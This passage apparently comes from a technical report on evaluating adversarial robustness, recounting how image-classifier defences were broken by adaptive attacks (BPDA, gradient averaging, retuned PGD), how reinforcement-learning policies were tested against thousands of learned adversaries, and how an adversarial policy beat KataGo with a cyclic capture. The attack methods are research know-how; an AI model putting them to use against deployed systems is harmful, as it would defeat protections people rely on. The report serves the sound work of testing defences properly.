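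The full-knowledge attack combined the classifier and the detector into a single function. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so "adversarial" became an eleventh, and the attack searched for a nearby picture that the function would place in a chosen wrong category among the original ten. Any such picture fools the classifier and passes the detector. The attack defeated the detector completely. The average change had to be 34% larger than for an undefended classifier, but people still could not see it.

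All ten detectors failed against attacks built for them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Carlini and Wagner also found that using the most obvious formula for the attacker's goal often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

The choice of images also misled designers. One detector looked for unusual statistical patterns and worked well on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced its success to the images' margins, where pixels are almost always exactly zero in the originals but typical attacks leave faint marks. On CIFAR-10, which has no blank margins, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and ordinary images.

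### Obfuscated gradients at a 2018 conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined papers accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and retested all nine methods whose white-box robustness was claimed but not mathematically proved. (One was a detection measure that its creators did not intend as a defence.) Since they did not pick out weak methods, their results are good evidence of how reliable such claims were at that conference.

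Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. Such a defence leaves gradient-based attacks without a useful gradient, but images that the model misclassifies still exist within the allowed perturbation limit. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly, all within the threat models the designers had set.

Thermometer encoding is one of several ways a defence can obfuscate gradients. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues called this a shattered gradient. To get around it, they ran the real defence when calculating the classifier's answer, but substituted a smooth approximation of the step that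 shatters the gradient when calculating the gradient itself. They named this technique backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.

Other defences randomly change the image or the network each time they classify, so the gradient from one run is unreliable for the next. An attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. A third group passes the image through a long chain of calculations, which makes the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Athalye and colleagues got around this by rewriting the problem in other variables or by using BPDA to avoid computing the gradient through the chain.

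The table shows percentage accuracy under attack for methods with clear figures from before and after an attack was written to break them. Adversarial training means training a classifier on attacks against it so that it learns to resist them.

| Method | Pictures | Designers' result | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80 | 30 |
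| Rebuilding the picture from altered or borrowed patches | ImageNet | over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend, which moves a picture towards more typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16 | 15 |

Most of these designers had thought about strong attacks. The designers of thermometer encoding wrote a gradient attack specifically for it, but the attack was weak. The designers of random resizing considered an attack that averaged over many more random patterns and dismissed it as "computationally impossible", but a modest sample of patterns turned out to be enough. PixelDefend's designers ruled out an attack on the whole defence because it would take too much computation and its gradients would vanish. The designers of a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network had tested only single-step attacks.

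Some of the original results showed signs that the white-box attacks were too weak. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training scored 80% under white-box attack but only 67% against images made for a different network. A proper white-box search should have reduced the score to 67% or lower.

Athalye and colleagues listed this as one of five warning signs. The other four are that single-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps, that random sampling finds adversarial images when gradient attacks do not, that allowing larger perturbations does not make attacks more successful, and that attacks still fail on some images when the perturbation size is unlimited.

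### Thirteen more defences in 2020

Designers responded to these retests by testing more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They retested thirteen recent defences and found every one substantially less robust than reported.

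Tramèr and colleagues chose defences from papers accepted at three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and reported on every defence they initially selected. All thirteen failed, but this does not give a failure rate for the whole field, because the researchers chose for variety and sometimes because a defence looked suspicious or instructive. The individual failures are well supported. The researchers published their code and contacted the designers of every defence, and all of them accepted that the attacks worked except one team, which did not reply.

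Despite the general improvement, at least three of the thirteen defences had no real adaptive evaluation. Other designers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, but an adaptive attack becomes static when a tester applies it unchanged to a different defence. For example, ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture. Its designers attacked it with BPDA but did not average the gradient over the random deletions. Adding that average reduced accuracy from 35% to 15%.

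Some of the original claims could not have been right. The designers of one defence against attackers who change a limited number of pixels reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST digits with 55 pixels changed, though earlier research had found that changing 25 can make people read a different digit. Another defence combined several networks using error-correcting codes, a method for recovering damaged messages. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change every colour value by up to half its full range. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every picture into the same flat grey, and a classifier that sees ten identical pictures from ten categories can get only one of them right. The designers had taken the result as evidence that their defence was not hiding gradients.

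The cause in that case was numerical. The code applied several functions in a row that nearly cancelled each other out but made the gradient unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed these functions, repeated the attack from several starting points and aimed at each wrong category in turn. At the usual perturbation limit of 0.031, accuracy fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

Not every defence collapsed. One trained a separate detector for each category on adversarial images, and Tramèr and colleagues thought its designers "seemed to have done everything right". But the designers' own attack was flawed because it tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors at once, when it needed to fool only one. Correcting this reduced the accuracy of one version from 30% to 11% and of another from 55% to 37%. Further steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point, so much of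 the second version's robustness may well be real.

### An ensemble defence, from 48% to zero

Ensemble Diversity, one of the thirteen, has no random elements and no steps that block the gradient. Its designers trained several networks together and added up the probabilities that they gave to each category. They hoped that a change that fooled one network would be less likely to fool the others if the networks differed enough. The training loss was:

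L = −α H(f(x)) − β Vol² + Σ ℓ(fₘ(x), y)

The last term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, summed over the networks fₘ. H is the entropy of their combined answer f(x), which rises as the probability spreads over more categories. For the volume term, the designers removed the leading category from each network's list of probabilities, scaled the rest to a standard length, and calculated the volume that these lists span when drawn as arrows. The volume is zero if two lists are identical and grows as they point in different directions, so the networks can agree on the right answer while disagreeing about the wrong ones. α and β set the weight of each term.

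The designers tested the ensemble with half a dozen attacks and reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 0.01. But three of the attacks were close variants of PGD, so a problem with one was likely to affect all three. Each of the three took only ten steps, each a tenth of the limit. A colour value could therefore move from its original value to the limit only if all ten steps went in the same direction, and it could never move from one end of the allowed range to the other.

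Tramèr and colleagues noticed two odd results before they ran anything. The ensemble scored 30.4% at a limit of 0.02, which seemed unlikely because one of the best adversarially trained classifiers scored 27.8%. PGD, which starts from a random point, also did worse than an otherwise identical attack that starts from the original picture, although random starting points normally help an attacker. They suspected that the attacks had stopped too early.

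They used the designers' own code and already-trained networks, and kept the limit of 0.01. Making each step three times as large reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250, after which more steps made no difference. Running the attack three times on each picture, from different random starts, reduced accuracy to 7%.

The remaining pictures seemed hard for PGD, so the team added another attack. It starts with a heavily altered picture that the ensemble already gets wrong, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original. Twenty steps reduced accuracy to 5%, and a few repetitions reduced it to zero.

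This was a clear example of weak search. The attackers kept the same perturbation set and defence, and their biggest gains came from changing the step size and the number of steps, which anyone could have adjusted. Tramèr and colleagues found more generally that the tools needed to break these defences already existed, but the designers had difficulty applying them.

### What survived, and on what terms

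One method held up in the 2018 retest with substantial robustness, a form of adversarial training in which the attack runs inside the training loop. For each batch of pictures, PGD searches the ball for damaging versions, and the network then adjusts its parameters θ to classify those versions correctly. In symbols, training looks for:

min over θ of E [ max ℓ(f(x + δ), y) over all permitted changes δ ]

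The part in brackets is the worst-case loss from the first section of this report, with PGD used to approximate the maximum. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 0.031 and could not refute the designers' claims. The method does not interfere with gradients, and its designers had already checked for all five warning signs.

The attack used in adversarial training has to be strong. When designers combined adversarial training with a defence that weakened their own attack, the network trained on images that were too easy and often ended up less robust than with adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training reached 30% accuracy under attack, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. k-Winners Take All, one of the thirteen defences from 2020, is a more extreme example. It deliberately destroys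 gradients by keeping only the largest outputs of each layer. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a usable gradient by averaging over 20,000 random points around each image, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

Adversarial training also protects mainly against the perturbations used in training. Athalye and colleagues noted that training only on L∞ attacks gives limited robustness to attacks that measure the size of a change differently. Even a designer who thoroughly searches the perturbations allowed in training therefore covers only a narrow range of attacks.

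### Attack types absent from training

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a test of this weakness. Designers may train on any attacks except those in the test. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote the paper in 2023 with a larger set of nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. They chose eight as the core of the test because they were varied and effective.

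The eight attacks change pictures in ways that a pixel limit does not describe. One lays wood-grain rings over the picture, one bends it, one adds snowflakes, and one covers it with coloured polygons. Each has settings, such as the brightness of each snowflake, and PGD searches for the ones that do the most harm. Kaufmann and colleagues gave the attacker white-box access and required defences to leave gradients available. They also checked that human volunteers could still recognise the objects at the attack strength used for the main score.

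That score is the classifier's average accuracy over the eight attacks. The table compares it, in per cent, with ordinary accuracy and with accuracy under an L∞ attack limited to 4/255.

| Model and training | Ordinary accuracy | L∞ attack | Eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial with L∞ | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial with L2 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
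| ViT-base, adversarial with L∞ | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, ordinary | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

Training a ResNet-50 against L∞ attacks raised its score on the new attacks from 1.6% to 10.0%. The gap between that and its 38.9% on the L∞ test is harder to interpret, because Kaufmann and colleagues chose how strong to make each new attack, and milder versions would have narrowed it. The ranking of the models is better evidence. The ResNet-50 trained against L∞ attacks beats the one trained against L2 attacks by 4.8 points on the L∞ test, the most common measure of robustness, but loses to it by 3.9 points on the new attacks.

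The large ConvNeXt model, which had no adversarial training, misclassifies every picture under the L∞ attack but scores almost twice as high on the unforeseen attacks as the L∞-trained ResNet-50. ConvNeXt is also newer, bigger and trained on more data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. It does show that a model can score zero on the usual test and still do better than average on others.

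An average over attack types also hides the worst results. The L∞-trained ResNet-50 scored 23.9% against wood grain but only 0.7% against the coloured polygons. Its accuracy could therefore be no higher than 0.7% if an attacker chose the most damaging of the eight attacks for each picture. For DINOv2, the best model in the table, the limit would be 14.2%, its score against snow.

Training a model against stronger versions of a known attack can make it less robust to other attacks. In the 2019 version of the test, which used a hundred ImageNet categories and a different scoring scale, Kang and colleagues raised the L∞ limit used in training from 4 to 16 colour steps. The score against L∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the score against six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. Kaufmann and colleagues tried training limits of 2, 4 and 8 on the full set of categories, and the score against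 unforeseen attacks was still rising at 8, so any harm seems to begin only at larger limits.

They also tested the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix that did best on both sets of image corruptions in the previous section. It scored 1.8%, barely better than ordinary training. Kaufmann and colleagues' distortions give results that correlate with ImageNet-C when the snow or pixelation is random, but they behave more like Lp attacks when an attacker optimises them, so resistance to random snow is weak evidence of resistance to the worst-case arrangement.

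Several methods improved the scores. Adding PixMix, which blends training pictures with intricate patterns, raised an adversarially trained network's unforeseen score on CIFAR-10 from 37.3% to 45.1% and also raised its ordinary accuracy. On a hundred-category version of ImageNet-UA, Dai and colleagues' penalty on variation raised another method's score from 26.2% to 29.5%.

### Guidelines, AutoAttack and RobustBench

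Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 guidelines in response to the early retests. They point out that running the best existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because researchers tuned those settings on older defences. They also correct a misuse of Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study, which included an attacker who did not know about the detector solely to expose defences that failed even against that attacker. Carlini and Wagner came to regret not explaining this, because other researchers might cite the study to justify testing against no stronger attacker.

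Tramèr and colleagues say such guidelines have clearly improved testing, though many of the thirteen defences they broke were published after the guidelines. Designers who follow the guidelines still write the attack, choose its settings and decide when to stop.

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, fixes most of those decisions in advance. It runs four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and a random search that needs no gradients. A designer cannot weaken it by choosing ten small steps, as happened with Ensemble Diversity. The random search can also succeed against a defence that only hides its gradients.

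A common set of attacks also made a public ranking practical. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues rank image defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack at fixed limits on perturbation size. They accept only defences that have usable gradients, make no random choices while classifying and run no optimisation loop, which rules out the main sources of obfuscated gradients. They flag entries whose AutoAttack result may be unreliable and invite outsiders to submit stronger adaptive attacks.

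These precautions are necessary because a published test is a static attack. A designer can run AutoAttack throughout development and keep whatever changes raise the score. Some of those changes will make the classifier more robust, and others may only make AutoAttack's four attacks less effective. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen cases that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have broken every defence. Designers of defences for language models later ran into the same problem.

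The five warning signs of obfuscated gradients became a fixed target in this way. Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that the signs might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers still began to treat a defence without the signs as proven sound. They argue that the checklist cannot show that a defence is sound, particularly if the defence adds random noise to the network, because a defence can obfuscate its gradients without showing any of the five signs.

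RobustBench was still available in May 2026, but the latest news item on its software page dated from May 2022, when Croce and colleagues added a set of more realistic image corruptions. In a 2026 study by Scionis and colleagues, nearly every defence changed rank when tested away from the customary limit, which suggests that a leaderboard with one limit per category rewards designers for robustness at that limit. AutoAttack prevents designers from choosing a weak search, but the organisers of the ranking still choose the perturbation set, and every competing designer knows it in advance.

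## Simulated robots: how many attackers a reinforcement learning policy is tested against

An image classifier judges one picture at a time, and a mistake on one has no effect on the next. A robot's policy makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces afterwards. Researchers therefore judge a policy by its return, the total reward it collects over an episode, meaning one run of the task. In training they usually give later rewards less weight:

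J(π) = E [ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Most of the tests below use MuJoCo, a program that simulates the physics of moving bodies. The simulated robots include Hopper, which has one leg, and Walker2d and HalfCheetah, which have two. All three earn reward mainly by moving forward. Hopper's policy receives 11 numbers describing the robot's position and speed, then sets three motors, up to 1,000 times in an episode.

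A tester can change the physics, for example by lengthening a pole, weakening gravity or making the floor slippery. The policy then receives correct information about an altered world. Alternatively, the tester can leave the physics unchanged and let an adversary alter what the policy observes. The adversary may replace the true reading s with any reading whose numbers each lie within ε of the originals, which is the L∞ limit from the image tests. This replacement doesn't move the robot's body, but it makes the policy act on false information about where the body is.

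### Hand-picked changes to the physics

Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, trained policies to withstand altered physics in nine simulated tasks. They picked three perturbations for each task by hand. In Cartpole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, they picked three pole lengths. The policy practised in the ordinary environment, but at each learning update the program calculated what would have happened under all three perturbations and learned from the worst outcome.

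The researchers then tested the policies on three further perturbations, which they had also chosen by hand. For Cartpole, these were pole lengths not used in training. They describe choosing both sets by hand as common practice, and defend it by arguing that practitioners often know their domain well.

That is a good reason to let an engineer choose the training set, but a weaker one for letting the same engineer choose the test. Testing a policy on new pole lengths checks whether it can handle more than the three lengths it learned from, but not whether it can handle a sticky wheel or a delayed motor.

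Within those limits, the robust policies did better than ordinary ones in all nine tasks. To test whether this was simply because their policies had learned from more varied experience, Mankowitz and colleagues gave the ordinary method many more samples, and more diverse ones, but it still did worse. They report similar results with more than three training perturbations, and chose three to save computation.

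### What benchmark builders now choose

Shared benchmarks move some of these choices from the designer to the benchmark's builders. In Robust Gymnasium, Gu and colleagues decided which parts of each task a tester can disturb and supplied two default types of random noise, Gaussian and uniform. The user still selects the task and the type, size and frequency of the disturbance. A designer can therefore still use the benchmark's options to build a favourable test.

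The user also decides whether the disturbance is present during training. Gu and colleagues tested ordinary policies trained with and without it, and performance fell faster for those trained without it. For the methods designed to be robust, they reported results with the disturbance present during both training and testing. This overlap is deliberate, and the results measure how well a method learns under a known disturbance.

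RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, leaves the designer less freedom. Its main test applies one set of 110 perturbation settings to every method that learns by interacting with the environment, and another set of 110 to every method that learns from recorded data. For the three walking robots, the builders chose to vary gravity, body shape and motor gearing by up to 40% above and below normal, in steps of 10%. Scores are on a scale where 0 is roughly the score of a random policy and 100 that of a good one. Robust methods beat standard ones by 10.3 points on the mildest settings and by 5.1 on the most severe.

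A separate test isolated individual kinds of change in 22 settings on Hopper, covering false observations, altered actions, changed physics and delays. Among methods that learn by interacting with the environment, DR-SAC did best under changed physics, which it was designed for, and also under delays. ATLA-SA, designed for false observations, did best on those and on altered actions. Among methods that learn from recorded data, the best performer depended on the kind of change.

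These results also depend on how well the builders' choices match each method's training. DR-SAC trains on randomly varied physics, which for the walking robots meant changing gravity, body shape and motor gearing by up to 10%. The main test varies the same three quantities, and its mildest settings are at the edge of the training range. In the isolated test, three of the five physics settings change motor gearing, though by up to 20%. DR-SAC's lead may therefore be partly due to which physical quantities the builders chose to vary.

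How important each kind of change appears can also depend on the task and on how large the builders make the change. When Chen and colleagues combined several changes, altered physics did the most damage in both tasks they examined. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated hands to play the piano and found that altered gravity and friction generally did less harm than altered actions or a displaced starting position. There is no common unit for comparing a 40% change in gravity with a displaced hand, so neither ranking shows which weakness matters more in general.

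RobustRLlib's isolated test includes only two deliberate attacks on observations. Both use a fixed formula to search, at each step, for the false reading that changes the policy's action most. Neither accounts for effects on later steps, an important limitation in a task where one bad step can lead to another.

### Attackers that learn

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Slightly wrong observations may barely change a policy's action, but on the dangerous route even a small deviation is disastrous. A good attacker therefore has to consider where each deviation will lead.

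Such an attacker can be trained by reinforcement learning. The policy under attack stays fixed, and the attacker receives the negative of the policy's reward at every step, so it learns to minimize the policy's return. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, also used such an attacker to train the policy, alternating between improving the attacker and improving the policy against it. The same idea applies to games, where the learned attacker is an opponent.

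Learned attackers can expose weaknesses that simpler attacks miss. Liang and colleagues tested a method called SA-DQN on the Atari game BankHeist. It scored 1,245 without an attack, 1,176 under a ten-step PGD attack on the screen image, and 489 under a learned attack with the same pixel limit.

Researchers commonly use three types of learned attack on simulated robots:

- **Robust SARSA** trains a network to estimate how much return each action will lead to, then alters observations to steer the policy towards poor actions.
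- **SA-RL** trains an adversary that directly outputs the false observation.
- **PA-AD** trains an adversary to name a harmful action, then uses the policy's gradient to find a false observation that will provoke it.

PA-AD's adversary has a simpler problem to learn than SA-RL's because a robot usually has fewer motors than sensor readings. In HalfCheetah, it chooses six numbers at each step instead of 17.

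A policy's true worst-case return is its return against the best possible adversary, but adversaries have to be trained, and training can fail. The learning rate, which controls how much the network changes after each batch of experience, may be so high that learning becomes unstable or so low that the adversary hardly improves. Other settings control how much the adversary explores. A poorly trained adversary does little damage, so the policy looks robust because the search was weak. Liang and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that estimates based on trained attackers can therefore be too optimistic.

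The designer also chooses which type of attacker the policy trains against. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), Sun, Zheng and colleagues compared policies trained against SA-RL with policies trained against PA-AD. Each did better than the other against the type of attack it had trained on. The researchers considered the PA-AD policies more robust overall because their advantage against PA-AD attacks was much larger than the SA-RL policies' advantage against SA-RL attacks.

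### 2,328 attackers for each policy

In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) examined how much robustness results depend on the attackers' training settings. They trained policies with six robust methods and attacked each one with 2,328 learned adversaries. Earlier studies had used 30 to 216.

The total consists of 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 Robust SARSA attackers. These come from 776 combinations of settings, each repeated with three random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), so 776 is the better measure of how varied the attackers were.

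Testing this many attackers matters if strong ones are rare. If only 1% of possible settings produce an attacker that can cripple a given policy, a random sample of 30 settings has a 74% chance of missing them all. The chance falls to 11% with 216 settings and to about 0.04% with 776.

PA-AD settings that work well against one defence are often a poor choice against another, so a designer cannot count on finding strong settings once and reusing them. Andam and colleagues ran 432 settings against all six defences and listed the strongest 5% for each, or about 22 settings. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of 22 that share four settings have a similarity of 4/40, or 0.1. The similarities between the defences' lists were low.

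Some of this disagreement could be due to chance. If many settings produce nearly equal attackers, small random differences will decide which ones are listed. Comparing the lists for two training runs of the same defence would show how much of the disagreement comes from the defences rather than chance.

Even so, the result means that an adaptive attack also needs training settings chosen for the defence it tests. Every learned adversary is already adaptive in one sense, because it trains against the policy it attacks. But if the tester copies the adversary's training settings from a study of another defence, that part of the attack is static, much like the reused step sizes in the image tests.

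Testing the six methods took about 8,292 CPU-hours per simulated environment, or nearly a year on one processor, excluding the time spent training the policies and choosing their settings. For one defence, Andam and colleagues also tried drawing 7, 14, 28 or 56 Robust SARSA settings at random, which takes less computation. The larger samples came closer to the full search, but none found a stronger attack. A team with limited computing time can learn something useful from random settings, though it will probably still overstate the policy's robustness.

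### Means, medians and the worst few attackers

With thousands of attackers, the tester also has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose two policies each face 100 attackers. Policy A earns a return of 4,000 against 97 of them and nothing against the other three, while Policy B earns 3,000 against all 100. Policy A has the higher mean (3,880) and the higher median (4,000), but an attacker who finds any of the three successful attacks can make Policy A fail completely.

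Andam and colleagues found the same pattern in real policies. When they compared five policies under 432 attacks, one that suffered catastrophic failures had higher mean and median returns than one that did not. They therefore reported the lowest return and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. Here, CVaR at level α is the average return against the most damaging fraction α of attackers.

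In the example, CVaR at 5% averages the five worst results. For Policy A these are three zeros and two returns of 4,000, so its CVaR is 1,600, while Policy B's is 3,000. At 20%, Policy A's CVaR rises to 3,400, which is higher than Policy B's. The choice of α can change which policy looks better, and it should depend on how serious a rare failure would be.

On Walker2d, Andam and colleagues found that their own method, Advis, did better than an older method, SA-Reg, when they averaged over the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, but worse when they included more.

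### Returns without attack and under the strongest attack

The six methods take different approaches to robustness. SA-Reg penalises a policy during training if a small error in its observations would greatly change its actions, and Radial trains it to improve a pessimistic bound on its performance. SA-ATLA alternates between training the policy and training an SA-RL attacker, and PA-ATLA does the same with a PA-AD attacker.

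WocaR-RL, which Liang and colleagues designed, avoids training an attacker. It calculates which actions a false observation could provoke and trains a network to estimate the resulting worst-case value:

Q(s, a) = E [ r + γ min Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′ that an attacker could provoke in s′ ]

The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the worst action an attacker could provoke in the next state. The policy then learns to prefer actions with a high worst-case value. Advis uses episodes the policy has already recorded to estimate returns under attack, giving more weight to episodes that a misled policy would be more likely to produce.

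The table shows Andam and colleagues' results. "Attacked" is the return against the most damaging of all the attackers.

| Method | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, attacked | Hopper, no attack | Hopper, attacked | Walker2d, no attack | Walker2d, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 | 3,487 | 859 | 3,114 | 543 |
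| SA-ATLA | 5,401 | 343 | 3,261 | 869 | 6,132 | 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 1,934 | 3,106 | 615 | 5,781 | 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 | −89 | 3,317 | 596 | 6,403 | 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 | 2,600 | 1,569 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

WocaR-RL had the highest return on HalfCheetah and Walker2d when it was not attacked, and the lowest on all three tasks when it was. Its return under attack on HalfCheetah was −89, close to the roughly −280 that a random policy scores on the scale Chen and colleagues use.

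Some older methods held up well on HalfCheetah. SA-Reg kept 77% of its return and Radial kept more than 99%. Both did much worse on the other two robots, so a designer who tested only on HalfCheetah would have greatly overestimated their robustness.

Training against one type of attacker did not reliably protect policies. On Walker2d, PA-ATLA had a return of 3,736 against the worst PA-AD attacker, the type it had trained on, but only 1,624 against Robust SARSA. SA-ATLA's return fell to 379 on Walker2d and 343 on HalfCheetah even against the type of attacker it had trained on.

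Liang and colleagues had described PA-AD as the strongest existing attack. Andam and colleagues tested 18 combinations of method and robot, and PA-AD was the most damaging attack in only one. Robust SARSA was the most damaging in ten and SA-RL in seven. A designer who searched with PA-AD alone, however thoroughly, would have missed the worst result in 17 of the 18 combinations.

### Andam and colleagues' own choices

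Andam and colleagues also tested a method they designed themselves, Advis, and it came first on all three robots. On HalfCheetah, it finished only 83 points ahead of Radial, although returns varied by several hundred points from one episode to the next and each method had only three training runs. Its leads on Hopper and Walker2d were larger, at 441 and 531 points, but its rivals' returns also varied more between episodes on those robots.

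The way they chose settings may also have inflated the results, because they used the same set of attackers to choose the settings and to report the results. They trained policies with many combinations of settings, removed those that did poorly without an attack, and tested the rest against 20 random attackers. They then ran the policies that passed against the full set of attackers and kept the settings that did best. They used this procedure for every method, but Advis was more likely to benefit from luck because they tried at least 90 combinations for it, compared with at most 72 for SA-Reg and Radial.

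Results also depend on the limit on observation changes. On Hopper, Andam and colleagues repeated the Robust SARSA attacks at three limits. Advis's lead over SA-Reg shrank from 640 points at 0.05 to 250 at the usual 0.075 and 37 at 0.1.

The largest uncertainty concerns the older methods, which Andam and colleagues reimplemented. Earlier studies had added SA-Reg's penalty to the other methods, but Andam and colleagues did not, because they wanted to isolate each method's contribution. The published WocaR-RL includes a weighted version of that penalty, which Liang and colleagues found improved robustness. Andam and colleagues' software can include the penalty, but they appear to have left it out of their comparison. The main comparison also has no undefended policy, so it does not show whether their version of WocaR-RL gave any protection.

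Training time also differs. Andam and colleagues trained every policy for two million steps and excluded one recent method because it had not learned the tasks by then. According to Chen and colleagues, the official settings for SA-ATLA use about five million steps.

Andam and colleagues found that WocaR-RL's released code omitted the weighting described in its paper, and that Radial's code used a different training objective from the published one. SA-Reg's code contained an error in how it searched for damaging observations, which carried over into later projects built on that code. Some published scores may therefore come from methods that differ slightly from those described in the papers.

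These differences make it hard to compare the new scores with the originals. Liang and colleagues reported that on Walker2d, WocaR-RL's worst-case return was 20% higher than PA-ATLA's under the strongest attack they used, which was PA-AD. Against PA-AD, Andam and colleagues' versions returned 284 for WocaR-RL and 3,736 for PA-ATLA, which reverses the order. But the two studies used different versions of the simulator, different implementations and different numbers of attackers, so the reversal does not show that the original measurement was wrong. Running the new attackers against Liang and colleagues' original trained policies would separate the effect of a stronger search from that of the new implementation. (The four researchers who designed WocaR-RL had also designed PA-AD, so they were testing their defence with an attack they knew well.)

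These objections apply less to the study's conclusions about attackers than to its ranking of defences. If an attacker within the agreed limits reduces a policy's return to almost nothing, that policy is not robust, whoever trained it. A high return after 2,328 attacks is weaker evidence, because all the attackers came from three families and none of them altered the physics.

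## Go programs trained against a known exploit

Adversaries in the simulated robot tests attacked a policy by falsifying its observations, but an adversary in a two-player game can exploit its opponent using only legal moves. An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to make a particular opponent play badly.

Much of the evidence comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board at the end. The rules fix the perturbation set, because an opponent may play any legal sequence of moves. The designer of a Go program can't narrow that set, but chooses which opponents to test the program against.

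### Self-play and search

KataGo, free software by David Wu, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began attacking it in 2022. It learns from the results of games it plays against itself, a method called self-play. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning.

KataGo also searches ahead during a game. On each "visit", the program follows a promising line of moves, adds a new position to its tree of possible continuations and evaluates it with the network. KataGo generally plays better with more visits per move, and with only one it does not look ahead. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* that KataGo's December 2023 network needs only 64 visits per move to exceed the highest rating any human has reached.

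KataGo usually trains by self-play, against an opponent that always plays to win but has the same blind spots as KataGo. Training can therefore leave those blind spots in place, even though idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

### The cyclic attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. Each adversary learned only from its own moves, because it had to exploit the victim rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. This requires grey-box access, which lets the attacker run the network on any position but not read its parameters. Training began against weak versions of the victim and moved to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose.

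The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary had learned to make KataGo pass while it was behind on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The same adversary then lost all 1,000 games against the patched KataGo, which also played without search.

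The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it exposed a more serious weakness. Without this second test, the patch would have looked like a complete success. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds and captures the ring, which usually decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A human player could avoid the loss by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

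At 4,096 visits, this cyclic attack won 95.7% of games against the patched program and 97.3% against ordinary KataGo. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who themselves lose to KataGo. It must therefore be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than playing better Go. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from game records and beat KataGo at 100,000 visits without help from a computer.

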